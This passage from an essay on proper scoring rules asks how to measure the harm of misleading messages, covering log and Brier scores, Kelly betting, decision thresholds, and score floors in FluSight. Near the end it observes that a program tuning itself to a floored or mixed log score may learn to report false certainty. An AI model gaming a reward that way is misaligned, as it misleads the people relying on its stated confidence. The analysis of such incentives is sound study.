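Several authors support premise 3. Bickel, citing Robert Winkler, writes that no rule other than the log score is consistent with using Bayes factors to decide how much weight each expert deserves. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, within the class of scores they study, only the log score gives a total that doesn't depend on the order and grouping of the data. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) adds that the difference between two log scores has a clear meaning for someone choosing between two models. If she starts with equal credence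 in both and considers either mistake equally bad, she should choose the model with the lower total. The comment finds no comparable justification for choosing by the Hyvärinen score, an alternative rule.

### Comparing forecasters and measuring harm

Misleadingness on the log score is also the logarithm of a Bayes factor comparing two forecasters, the listener before the message and the listener after it. The hiker's credence that the bridge was gone fell from 0.8 to 0.2, so the discovery that it is gone favours her earlier self over her later self by a factor of 4.

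This explains why the log score counts message B, which lowered the probability a listener gave the truth from 0.01 to 0.0001, as worse than message A, which lowered it from 0.5 to 0.01. Learning the truth would favour the listener's earlier belief over the later one by a factor of 100 after B and 50 after A. But we wanted to know which message did more harm, and a Bayes factor doesn't measure what either listener lost by believing the message.

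Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for choosing between forecasters but questionable for judging messages. McCutcheon defends a similar premise by arguing that accuracy should mirror confirmation, so if an outcome supports one set of probabilities more than another, the first should count as more accurate. Selten accepted that the log score has this theoretical advantage but recommended against using it.

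Even in forecasting, an infinite Bayes factor can lead to a strange choice. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to what happens on 999 of 1,000 days and zero to what happens on the other, while a second always gives 0.5. The evidence decisively favors the second. This is right if exactly one of the forecasters has the correct probabilities and we want to know which, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should still listen to the first.

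Premise 1 also has a drawback, because the total includes predictions made before anyone had learned from the data. Fong and Holmes generated 100 data points from a sloping line with random noise and fitted several models. When they began with extremely vague expectations about the slope, the total log loss was 160.8 for the sloping line and 158.8 for a flat one, so the wrong model scored better. When they used a tenth of the data to fit the models before scoring them, the losses on a comparable scale were 150.9 for the sloping line and 153.8 for the flat one. Fong and Holmes recommend this delay, although they acknowledge that the score is then no longer fully independent of how the data are ordered and grouped. So even people who value that independence may give up some of it when they care more about how well a model predicts now.

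### Betting everything

The argument from betting comes closer to showing that extreme error is harmful.

1. If a person divides all her wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to her credences, and reinvests what she wins, her log loss fixes how fast her wealth grows at given odds.
2. If she gives the truth a credence of zero, she loses everything and can't win it back.
3. The harm done by a false belief is the growth that it costs someone who bets in this way.
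4. So a false belief can do unlimited harm.

The mathematics comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire never makes mistakes, he should stake everything on each game, and his money doubles every time.

Now suppose the wire is right only 80% of the time. If the gambler still stakes everything, he multiplies his money by 1.6 per game on average, or by 110 over ten games. But this average comes from a 10.7% chance of having 1,024 times his original money and an 89.3% chance of having none. If he keeps staking everything forever, he is certain to go broke. Kelly showed that his money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes 60% of it each time. A win then multiplies his money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4, so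 in the long run it grows by about 21% per game.

Staking 60% on one team is equivalent to staking 80% on it and 20% on the other, since at even money 20% on each side cancels out. So the best gambler divides his money according to his credences. In general, suppose that a dollar staked on the true outcome t returns α dollars, and that he staked a fraction q of his wealth on it. His wealth is multiplied by qα, and

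ln(qα) = ln α − log loss

The odds are the same for everybody, so the difference between two gamblers' growth rates equals the difference between their average log losses. Du concludes that a bookmaker who sets fair odds from a forecast with a better Brier score but a worse log score should expect to lose money to a gambler who uses the other forecast.

The same equation lets us interpret a message's effect on the log score as a change in wealth. If the hiker could bet at even money on whether the bridge was gone, her original credence of 0.8 that it was gone would have multiplied her wealth by 1.6. After hearing the man's lie, she would have multiplied it by only 0.4. The lie would therefore have left her with a quarter of the wealth she would otherwise have had, which corresponds to a loss of 1.39 nats in log score. If he had made her certain that the bridge was standing, she would have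 bet all her money on that and lost it.

### How much people stake

Premises 1 and 2 are correct under Kelly's conditions, but premise 3 is much harder to accept, because few people stake everything they have on each belief. Suppose the hiker always keeps part of her wealth out of the bet and divides the rest according to her credences. The table shows how much the logarithm of her wealth falls, at even odds, when a message lowers her credence in the truth from 0.8.

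| Credence after the message | She stakes everything | She stakes half | She stakes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.94 | 0.161 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.96 | 0.164 |

If she keeps anything back, the harm is limited, and most of it has already occurred by the time her credence reaches 0.2. A defender can reply that someone truly certain would see no reason to keep anything back. That may be true of Kelly's gambler, but many people who call themselves certain would refuse to bet their house.

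Kelly's result requires that the gambler can reinvest his profits and choose how much to bet on each outcome. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If he gives zero credence to the outcome that occurs, he loses that week's dollar and has another the next week. His losses add up instead of multiplying, so no single belief can ruin him. And when a racetrack takes a cut of the money, a gambler who isn't certain of the result keeps some of his wealth out of the betting, so the simple link between wealth and log loss no longer holds.

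Kelly also wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because it represents what money is worth to the gambler. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, he wrote, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. For a gambler who thinks bankruptcy is very bad but not infinitely bad, the harm of assigning zero probability to something that then happens is finite, even though the logarithm of his wealth is minus infinity.

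Du makes a related point about all such interpretations. If we know somebody is in Kelly's situation, we can measure her money directly and don't need a scoring rule, and if we don't know her situation, the bets are only an illustration. He also cites work by Jose and Winkler showing that the power and spherical families of scores represent profits in other decision problems. The Brier score belongs to the power family, so interpreting scores as profits can also support a bounded rule.

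### What the premises would establish

The premises about locality imply that a listener's inaccuracy has no maximum, and the premises about evidence imply that there is no limit to how far the truth can discredit her predictions. We can't infer from either result how much harm a message did unless we also assume that harm is proportional to inaccuracy or to discredit. For example, a listener who is certain of a falsehood about a distant star may be infinitely inaccurate but suffer no harm.

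The betting argument needs no such addition, because its third premise is already about harm. If we grant that premise, the log score gives the right penalty at every credence, including zero. But the premise describes a person who repeatedly stakes all she has. For anyone who keeps a reserve, the same reasoning leads to a penalty with a maximum.

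## Which decisions justify an unlimited penalty

Kelly's gambler stakes everything on his beliefs, but most people use a belief to choose between a few options, as when they decide whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) derives a person's scoring rule from the decisions she expects to face. We can also reverse his method and ask what decisions a listener would have to face for the log score to measure her losses correctly.

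### A single decision

Levinstein's example is Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her losses are as follows.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| No umbrella | 4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is x, she expects to lose 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should take it if x is above 2/5. That is her threshold, the credence above which she should act as if the claim were true. She loses at least 1 in rain whatever she does, so a wrong choice adds a loss of 3 on a wet day and 2 on a dry one. Levinstein calls the sum of these extra losses, 5, the stakes. The two mistakes account for 3/5 and 2/5 of the stakes.

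Any choice between acting and not acting on a claim can be described by its stakes, W, and a threshold, c, which is the probability above which acting is better. The loss is (1 − c) × W for failing to act on a true claim and c × W for acting on a false one.

We could score Alice's credence by the loss it causes her in this one decision. The resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all credences on the same side of 2/5 lead to the same choice. If it is going to rain, a lie that lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.5 does her no harm, but one that lowers it to 0.3 gets her wet.

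### An unknown decision

When a message arrives, the listener often doesn't know what she will use it for. Levinstein therefore averages over the possible decisions. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face a decision with a threshold of 1/2 and stakes of 1, or one with a threshold of 2/3 and stakes of 15. If her credence in a truth falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she will get only the second decision wrong, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 1/3 × 15 = 2.5. A further fall to 0.4 adds 0.5 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.25.

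If the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, each threshold c gets a weight w(c), which is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by its expected stakes. For someone with credence q in the claim,

loss if the claim is true = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1

loss if the claim is false = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = q

The first integral covers the thresholds above her credence, where she fails to act on a truth, and the second covers those below it, where she acts on a falsehood. A message that lowers her credence in a truth from p to q increases her penalty by the first integrand integrated from q to p, because her choices at all other thresholds stay the same.

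Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that this method of scoring includes all proper scoring rules as special cases. At every threshold, a person who acts on her own credence makes the choice with the lowest expected loss. She therefore can't expect any other credence to do better on average, so the formulas always produce a proper rule. If every range of thresholds has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, because any other credence would lead her to some wrong choices.

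*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof of the converse for smooth rules. Let T(q) be the loss if the claim is true and F(q) the loss if it is false. Under a strictly proper rule, the loss that someone with credence p expects from holding q is lowest at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

p T′(p) + (1 − p) F′(p) = 0

−T′(p) / (1 − p) = F′(p) / p

Both sides of the second equation equal the weight w(p), so we can find the weights behind any smooth proper rule by differentiating it, even if its inventor never thought about decisions.

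For the log score, T(q) = −ln q, so T′(q) = −1/q and

w(c) = 1 / [c(1 − c)]

Substituting this weight into the first formula cancels the factor 1 − c and leaves the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. For the Brier score, T′(q) = −2(1 − q), so w(c) = 2 at every threshold, and the first formula gives (1 − q)² again. Levinstein also gives the spherical score's weight, which is highest at a threshold of one half.

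| Rule | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 4 | 101 | 10,001 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | 2.83 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Levinstein describes a situation that the Brier score fits exactly. Someone will offer you a ticket that pays $2 if a claim is true, at a price chosen at random between $0 and $2. Every threshold is then equally likely, and the stakes are always $2.

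We can construct a similar case for the log score by keeping every threshold equally likely but setting the stakes at threshold c to 1/[c(1 − c)]. The loss from a needless precaution is then 1/(1 − c), which is close to 1 when the threshold is low, and the loss from failing to take a necessary one is 1/c. The listener must be as likely to meet a threshold near one in a million as one near a half. At one in a million, a precaution that entails a loss of about 1 must prevent a loss of about a million.

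### When the penalty has no ceiling

Someone with zero credence in a truth never acts on it, so her loss is the first integral taken over all thresholds, from 0 to 1. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the penalty grows without limit as credence in the truth approaches zero if the total weight on thresholds near zero is infinite. If that total is finite, the penalty has a ceiling, at least for all the rules in common use. (A rule could also have an infinite loss because of its weights near 1, but then every credence short of certainty in the truth would incur it.)

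Near zero, the log score's weight at threshold c is approximately 1/c. Thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 therefore add 2.30 nats to the integral. Those between 0.001 and 0.01 add another 2.30, as does each tenfold range below that, so the total is infinite. A weight can also grow without limit near zero and still have a finite total. For example, the total for 1/√c between 0 and 0.01 is only 0.2.

Since each weight is a probability density multiplied by expected stakes, the total weight is the listener's expected stakes. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this total can be infinite only if the stakes have no upper limit, however often low thresholds come up. If she can never lose more than some fixed amount by a wrong choice, her penalty for any false belief can't exceed that amount. Her penalty is also limited if she faces a finite number of decisions, each with limited stakes.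 A gambler who values her money by its logarithm has unlimited stakes, because she counts bankruptcy as infinitely bad.

Buja and colleagues introduced a family of rules that shows how the ceiling depends on the weights. Its weight function has the shape of a beta distribution:

w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

Setting both α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) state in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that, for values above zero, the loss can't exceed B(α, β + 1) if the claim is true or B(α + 1, β) if it is false, where B is the beta function. The next table applies several of these rules to message A, which lowered credence in a truth from 0.5 to 0.01, and message B, which lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001.

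| α and β | Ceiling | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log score) | none | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 9.86 | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 (half the Brier score) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The rows use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row. The log score ranks B as worse than A, but the two messages tie when α and β are only about 0.04, and A is worse at higher values. Someone who thinks B is worse must therefore give thresholds below 0.01 nearly as much weight as the log score does.

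The weights can favour low thresholds even more than the log score does. Boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, minimizes a loss that corresponds to α = β = −1/2. On the scale that Buja and colleagues use for this loss, A's penalty is 9 and B's is 90. They suspect that boosting works despite this loss, and they think that both this loss and the log score may give too much weight to extreme thresholds. They warn that a model fitted to do well at both extremes can do badly at both.

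If α and β differ, the rule treats the two kinds of error differently, and α must be the larger to penalize overconfidence more. Raghu and colleagues, who score AI agents' running estimates of whether they will complete a task, suggest making α smaller than β to emphasize cases where an agent expects success and fails. By their own formulas, this penalizes excessive pessimism more. With their values of α = 2 and β = 4, an agent that is certain of success and fails loses at most 1/60, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds loses up to 1/30.

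### The mushroom

Suppose a listener has picked a poisonous mushroom, and a message lowers her credence that it is poisonous from 0.01 to 0.0001. This is the same fall as in message B, so the penalty is 4.61 under the log score and 0.020 under the Brier score.

To find out how much she loses because of the message, we need her threshold for throwing the mushroom away. Suppose eating it is worth 1 to her if it is safe and −h if it is poisonous. She should throw it away if her credence that it is poisonous is above 1/(1 + h).

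| Cost of poisoning, in meals | Threshold | Choice at 0.01 | Choice at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | eats it | eats it |
| 999 | 0.001 | throws it away | eats it |
| 999,999 | 0.000001 | throws it away | throws it away |

The message changes what she does only if poisoning is as bad as losing between 99 and 9,999 meals. If the mushroom causes a mild stomach ache, she would have eaten it anyway. If it is deadly, she throws it away even after the message, because one chance in ten thousand of dying is too great a risk for a meal. A message that lowered her credence from 0.5 to 0.01 would change what she does if poisoning were as bad as losing between 1 and 99 meals. So whether A or B is worse depends on how harmful the poison is.

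Thresholds are low when a cheap precaution can prevent a very large loss. Larger stakes alone don't lower them. Cooking for a thousand guests instead of one, for example, multiplies both the value of the meal and the harm from poisoning by a thousand, so the threshold doesn't change. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, use the same calculation for someone deciding whether to have a person review an AI system's answer before releasing it. If a review costs C and a faulty answer costs L, the decision-maker should order the review when the probability of a fault exceeds C/L. For a $5 review, the threshold is one in ten if an error costs $50, and one in a million if it costs $5 million.

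Checking a fact is often the easiest precaution, which helps the case for the log score. In the first row of the table, poisoning is as bad as losing nine meals, and the listener eats the mushroom at either credence. Suppose she owns a reliable field guide, and the trouble of looking the mushroom up equals the loss of a hundredth of a meal. Checking is worthwhile if her credence that the mushroom is poisonous is above 0.01/9, or about 0.001. At 0.01 she checks, and avoids a stomach ache if the mushroom is poisonous, but at 0.0001 she doesn't check. A message can therefore do harm by making someone too confident to check, even if it wouldn't have changed her choice when checking wasn't an option.

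The log score adds the same 4.61 nats to the penalty for any hundredfold fall in the probability given to the truth, even a fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million. Few people face decisions in that range. Levinstein gives the example of his house burning down. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters to him, because at 0.01 he would pay a good deal for insurance. The difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ hardly matters to him, so the log score fits his needs near zero only up to a point. For rain, he thinks the spherical score is a better approximation, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not. Somebody who agrees with him about the house could give no weight to decision thresholds below one in a million, which would also cap the penalty.

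The weights also affect which evidence is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team will win. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain. Her expected Brier loss is 0.1875 with the first option and 0.2 with the second, so the first is better by the Brier score. Her expected log losses are 0.56 and 0.55, so the second is narrowly better by the log score.

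### Whether beliefs matter only for decisions

Levinstein assumes that beliefs have value only because of what people do with them. Many philosophers who use scoring rules reject this and regard accuracy as good in itself. On their view, a lie about a distant star harms the person who believes it, even if none of her decisions ever depend on the star. Levinstein does not claim to refute them. He gives very little weight to a claim about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, because hardly anyone will ever bet on it.

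Schervish's theorem applies even to a scoring rule chosen for purely epistemic reasons. Someone who uses the log score because she thinks only the credence in the truth matters still ranks beliefs exactly as if she faced decisions with unlimited stakes at tiny thresholds. She can fairly call this a mathematical coincidence as long as she is measuring accuracy. But if she uses the same score to say that one message did more harm than another, the people concerned can reasonably ask why she gave so much weight to decisions they will never make.

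Some harms don't fit Levinstein's framework. He assumes for simplicity that a belief doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and that people don't value their beliefs directly. Ordinary lies often violate these assumptions. A student convinced that she will fail may stop studying and fail as a result. Someone who believes that her colleagues dislike her is unhappy even if she treats them no differently. An evaluator would have to count these harms separately, and neither is a reason to expect a penalty that grows with the logarithm of credence.

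### Whether anyone can know the weights

An evaluator who accepts the practical approach needs to know how often each threshold arises and how much is at stake, and for some uses she can estimate both well. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the relative cost of the two kinds of error in advance and averages over differences in the data. It also recounts how the statistician David Hand independently rediscovered the link between proper rules and costs. He used it to criticize the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of classifiers, for implying an undesirable spread of costs.

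*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the continuous ranked probability score in weather forecasting. Anyone who chooses a score implicitly makes assumptions about how harmful different errors are, and this score may put too little weight on the part of a forecast that matters for a particular decision.

When the losses from errors are uncertain, Buja and colleagues recommend spreading the weight over a plausible range of thresholds. This works well for a range like 0.1 to 0.3, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a penalty should be infinite, because that depends on thresholds lower than any people have used in practice. Past decisions can't show whether the weights continue to rise like 1/c below one in a trillion. The better evidence is indirect. If a listener can lose only a limited amount, the total penalty must be finite, even though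 nobody can say exactly what it is.

The choice of weights can greatly affect a comparison. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scored ten volunteers' forecasts of the same 21 world events. The correlation between the volunteers' rankings on the Brier and log scores was only 0.15, compared with 0.991 for the total marks of Bickel's students. One volunteer came third on the Brier score and last on the log score because some of their extreme probabilities were wrong. Ten people is a small group, but a larger comparison in the same paper also depended on the weights. The average forecast beat 519 of 624 individual forecasters under the Brier score, but only 333 under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasizes low thresholds. The average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay the same, and this rule penalized it when they changed.

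Merkle and Steyvers suggest that an evaluator first choose a typical threshold, α/(α + β), and then decide how tightly to concentrate the weights around it. They found that the concentration made little difference to their results when the typical threshold was between 0.2 and 0.8, but made more difference at more extreme thresholds. A rough guess at the weights is therefore least adequate in the cases where an unlimited penalty might be appropriate.

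### One message with many listeners

A public message reaches people who will use it in different ways. Merkle and Steyvers note that when several decision makers rely on the same forecast, it can be difficult or impossible to fit a rule to their needs.

Adding the weights solves part of the problem. If everyone's credence falls from p to q, the total harm is the integral of (1 − c) times the sum of their weights. Suppose a website tells a million readers that the mushroom is safe, and their credence that it is poisonous falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. A hundred of them have the mushroom in their kitchen and would throw it away at a threshold of 0.001, and the others will never pick a mushroom. Each of the hundred loses 999 meals and the others lose nothing, so the total harm is 99,900 meals. An evaluator who assumed that the readers' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as under the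 Brier score with equal stakes, would expect the message to change the decisions of 9,900 people.

This method requires her to compare losses between people, and she can use a single set of weights only if the readers have the same credences. If experienced foragers trust the website less than beginners do, she has to calculate the harm to each group separately. The sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. If the message left one reader certain of the falsehood, and that reader had infinite expected stakes, the total would be infinite no matter how little the message affected anyone else.

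Even the topic of a message doesn't determine the weights. The same false sentence about a mushroom may lead to poisonings on a foragers' forum but only lose someone a point in a pub quiz. An evaluator who doesn't know where the sentence will appear has to guess which decisions it will influence, even when using the log score.

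## Caps, floors and clipping

Most people who use the log score cap it so that the loss can't become infinite. A cap here is any method that keeps the loss from rising above a chosen value. Some of these methods reward people for claiming more certainty than they have, and the height of the cap can determine which of two forecasters scores better.

### Four devices

One way to cap the penalty is to forbid extreme forecasts. Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The worst possible log loss is then −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this as −897 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

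With clipping, people can report any credence, but the evaluator changes extreme values before scoring them. The evaluator chooses a small number ε, raises any credence below ε to ε, and lowers any credence above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, does this when it calculates log loss.

A floor changes less than clipping does, because the evaluator adjusts only the credence given to the outcome that occurred, raising it to ε if it was lower. A forecaster who was certain and right still has a loss of exactly zero, whereas clipping would give her a small loss of −ln(1 − ε). The name comes from papers in which scores are rewards, so the limit is a minimum.

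Mixing blends every reported distribution with a uniform one, which gives all outcomes the same probability. If the uniform part has a share m of the blend and there are n outcomes, then

credence used for scoring = (1 − m) × q + m/n

and the smallest value this can take is m/n. With two outcomes and a share of 0.2%, that is 0.001.

Under all four devices, the maximum penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the smallest credence that can enter the formula. A smallest credence of 10⁻³ gives a maximum of 6.9 nats, 10⁻⁶ gives 13.8 and 10⁻¹⁵ gives 34.5.

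### Which devices keep people honest

Forbidding extreme reports gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Anyone whose credence lies in the permitted range still does best to report it. If the lowest permitted report is 0.001, someone with a credence of 0.0005 does best to report 0.001, the nearest permitted value.

Clipping at both ends has the same effect on a single claim, except that the evaluator makes the adjustment. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, if ε is 0.001, someone with a credence of 0.0005 expects a loss of 0.00445 whether she reports 0.0005, 0.001 or 0, which would be claiming certainty.

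A floor is improper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove this for a system that trains a language model to forecast events and uses scores as rewards. Their training code includes a log score with a floor at 0.001. Suppose that a claim has a true chance of 0.0005. An honest forecaster and one who calls the claim certainly false expect these losses:

honest: 0.0005 × 6.908 + 0.9995 × 0.0005 = 0.00395

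certain: 0.0005 × 6.908 + 0.9995 × 0 = 0.00345

If the claim turns out true, both pay the maximum. If it turns out false, the certain forecaster pays nothing and the honest one pays a little for her doubt. In general, for a doubt of δ below the floor, certainty saves

−(1 − δ) × ln(1 − δ)

which is roughly δ itself. Ye and colleagues point out that the score agrees with the ordinary log score for every credence above the floor, and that this isn't enough to make honesty the best policy. They used the Brier score for their main experiments, and it needs no floor.

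The temptation to claim certainty also exists when doubt is somewhat above the floor. Someone whose doubt is 0.002 expects a loss of 0.0144 if she is honest and 0.0138 if she claims certainty, because the floor limits her penalty if she is wrong, and claiming certainty avoids the small penalty for admitting doubt if she is right. Claiming certainty lowers the expected loss only when doubt is below about 0.0027, or the floor multiplied by e. The reduction is greatest when the doubt equals the floor, and even then it is only about 0.001 nats.

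With three or more outcomes, clipping every credence at both ends can be improper too. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a forecaster's credences are 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005. The third will count as 0.001 even if she reports zero, so she can split its 0.0005 between the other two and reduce her expected loss by about 0.0005 nats. The evaluator can prevent this by scoring the permitted distribution that has the lowest expected loss under the reported credences. No forecaster can then expect to gain by misreporting her credences.

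Mixing encourages forecasters to exaggerate at every level of confidence, because they want the blend, rather than their report, to match what they believe. If the uniform part is 0.2%, someone with a credence of 0.99 should report 0.991, and someone with a credence of 0.999 or above should report 1. These changes are small, but they grow with the uniform share. At 20%, someone with a credence of 0.8 should report 0.875, and someone with a credence of 0.9 should report 1.

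Metaculus uses a form of mixing for quantities such as dates and growth rates. It adds a uniform layer to every forecaster's probability density. This layer has a height of 0.01, a hundredth of the height of a flat forecast, so no forecast can score more than 4.6 nats worse than a flat one. The site describes the result as a proper score, which is right if we treat the blended curve as the forecast. But if a forecaster enters exactly the curve she believes, the site scores a slightly flatter one, so she could do a little better by entering a slightly sharper curve.

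### Leaving a listener certain

An evaluator who scores messages instead of forecasts can't forbid extreme credences, because she doesn't control what listeners believe. She can still clip, floor or mix the credences of her reference listener. Any of these restores the comparisons that infinite losses made impossible. With a floor at 0.001, a single listener with zero credence in the truth adds 0.007 nats to the average loss of an audience of a thousand, while an audience entirely at zero has an average loss of 6.9 nats. A further lie to a listener already at zero has a misleadingness of zero.

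Once the truth is known and the message has been sent, the choice between clipping and a floor makes little difference. A lie that lowers a listener's probability for the truth from 0.5 to zero measures 6.2 nats either way. The choice matters when somebody uses the measure to decide what to say, as in Krauss's account, where a speaker's blame depends on the damage she expects to do.

Suppose a speaker is 99.95% sure of a claim. He can pass on his own credence to a listener, or speak so firmly that she becomes certain. The table gives the loss he expects her to have afterwards, with each device set to limit the loss to 6.9 nats.

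| Device | Listener left at 0.9995 | Listener left certain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00430 | infinite |
| Clipping at both ends | 0.00445 | 0.00445 |
| Floor | 0.00395 | 0.00345 |
| Mixing | 0.00475 | 0.00445 |

Under an uncapped log score, a person must not remove someone else's last doubt. With clipping, his score is the same whether or not he removes it. With a floor or mixing, he scores slightly better by making the other person certain, so devices meant to soften the penalty for certainty end up rewarding it. The same applies to the mechanic who was 99.9% sure about a car's brakes, because her doubt of 0.001 is also below 0.0027.

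The reward is too small for a human speaker to notice, but a program that adjusts its behaviour to improve its average score over many thousands of cases may find it. The reward encourages the wrong behaviour in exactly the cases Cromwell's rule covers.

### The influenza forecasts

The best-documented case of a capped log score is FluSight, a forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Since the 2013/14 season, teams have predicted measures of the flu season, including the week it will peak and the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. For several years, they spread probability over a list of bins.

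CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* describes an early season in which a forecast's score was the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the correct bin and its two neighbours. If that total was zero, the logarithm was undefined and the forecast scored −10. Forecasts that teams failed to submit also scored −10.

Read literally, the rule gave −10 only to forecasts of exactly zero. A team that gave the outcome one chance in a million got −13.8, and would have scored better by giving it no chance at all. The repair to the European Central Bank's survey described earlier has the same problem, because moving 1% into an empty range gives a forecaster who said zero a lower loss than one who said 0.5%. A later paper, *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, describes a rule that avoids this problem by using the larger of −10 and the logarithm of the probability,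 so all probabilities below about 0.000045 get the same score.

That version is an ordinary floor, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that it makes the score improper. The effect here is small. A team could gain at most about 0.00005 nats by reporting zero for a bin it considered unlikely but possible. Doing this in nearly all of the 131 bins for the share of doctors' visits would gain it less than 0.006 nats.

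Adding up neighbouring bins did more harm. The organizers wanted to reward forecasts that were close enough to be useful, so they counted the bins within a fixed distance d on either side of the correct one. In later seasons d was one week for timing and five bins for the share of doctors' visits. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed that this amounts to blurring the forecast before scoring it. Each bin's probability becomes the average over itself and its neighbours, and

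multibin loss = log loss of the blurred forecast − ln(2d + 1)

The log score is proper, so a team does best if the blurred forecast matches its beliefs. To achieve that, it must submit a forecast sharper than its beliefs, for the same reason that mixing encourages exaggeration.

In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster thinks the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/3. If she reports those probabilities, her expected loss is 0.270. If she claims to be certain of week 4, her loss is zero whichever of the three weeks is the peak. In another example, she believes the probabilities for weeks 2 to 6 are 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. Her best report drops weeks 2 and 6 and gives the other three 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which lowers her expected loss from 0.447 to 0.375. The best report can even favour a different week from the one the forecaster thinks most likely. If she believes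 week 2 has a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over the next four weeks, she should report a probability of about 91% for week 3.

Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in the 2016/17 season. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The average loss for the share of doctors' visits one week ahead fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The smallest improvement was for the height of the peak, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.59. Many of the altered forecasts were rows of separate spikes, which he thought were unlikely to help health officials. He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but modellers commonly tune their methods to the score used to evaluate them, and they could end up with such forecasts without knowing why.

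The CDC stopped adding up neighbouring bins from the 2019/20 season but kept the floor at −10. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change in scoring to Bracher's criticism and the reply to it. After the pandemic began, the challenge switched to forecasting hospital admissions and to a different kind of score. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the seasons up to 2019/20 with the log score and those from 2021/22 with the weighted interval score. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) also uses the weighted interval score.

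For the weighted interval score, forecasters state ranges instead of bins. If a forecaster gives a range from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, and the result is y, her loss for that range is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range)

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. A forecaster who gives an 80% range of 20 to 100 admissions loses 80 if the result is in the range, and 80 + 10 × 30 = 380 if it is 130. The full score is a weighted average over several ranges and the forecaster's median. It is proper and needs no cap to remain finite, because a result that the forecaster thought impossible costs her only in proportion to how far outside the ranges it lies.

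Bracher and colleagues compare the log score and the interval score, where lower is better for both, using two forecasts of how many hospital beds a city will need. The first forecast centres on 60 beds, and the second centres on 80 with less spread. The city turns out to need 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its longer tail gave 190 a higher probability. The second gets a better interval score, 88.9 to 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). The second would also have prompted better preparation, since its pessimistic scenario was 128 beds and the first one's was 118. A floor at 10 nats would have made the log score even less informative, because the two forecasts would have tied if the city had needed more than about 205 beds.

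They see it as an advantage that nobody has to choose an arbitrary cut-off. They add that the harsher log score may be more suitable if a single misguided forecast is very damaging, and that the choice of score depends on what health officials and the public care about.

### When the cap decides the ranking

An arbitrary cut-off matters most when some credences are exactly zero. Suppose that two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gives the truth a credence of 0.95 on 99 of them and zero on the other. System B gives it 0.8 every time. System B's average log loss is 0.223. System A's is

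0.99 × 0.0513 + 0.01 × ceiling

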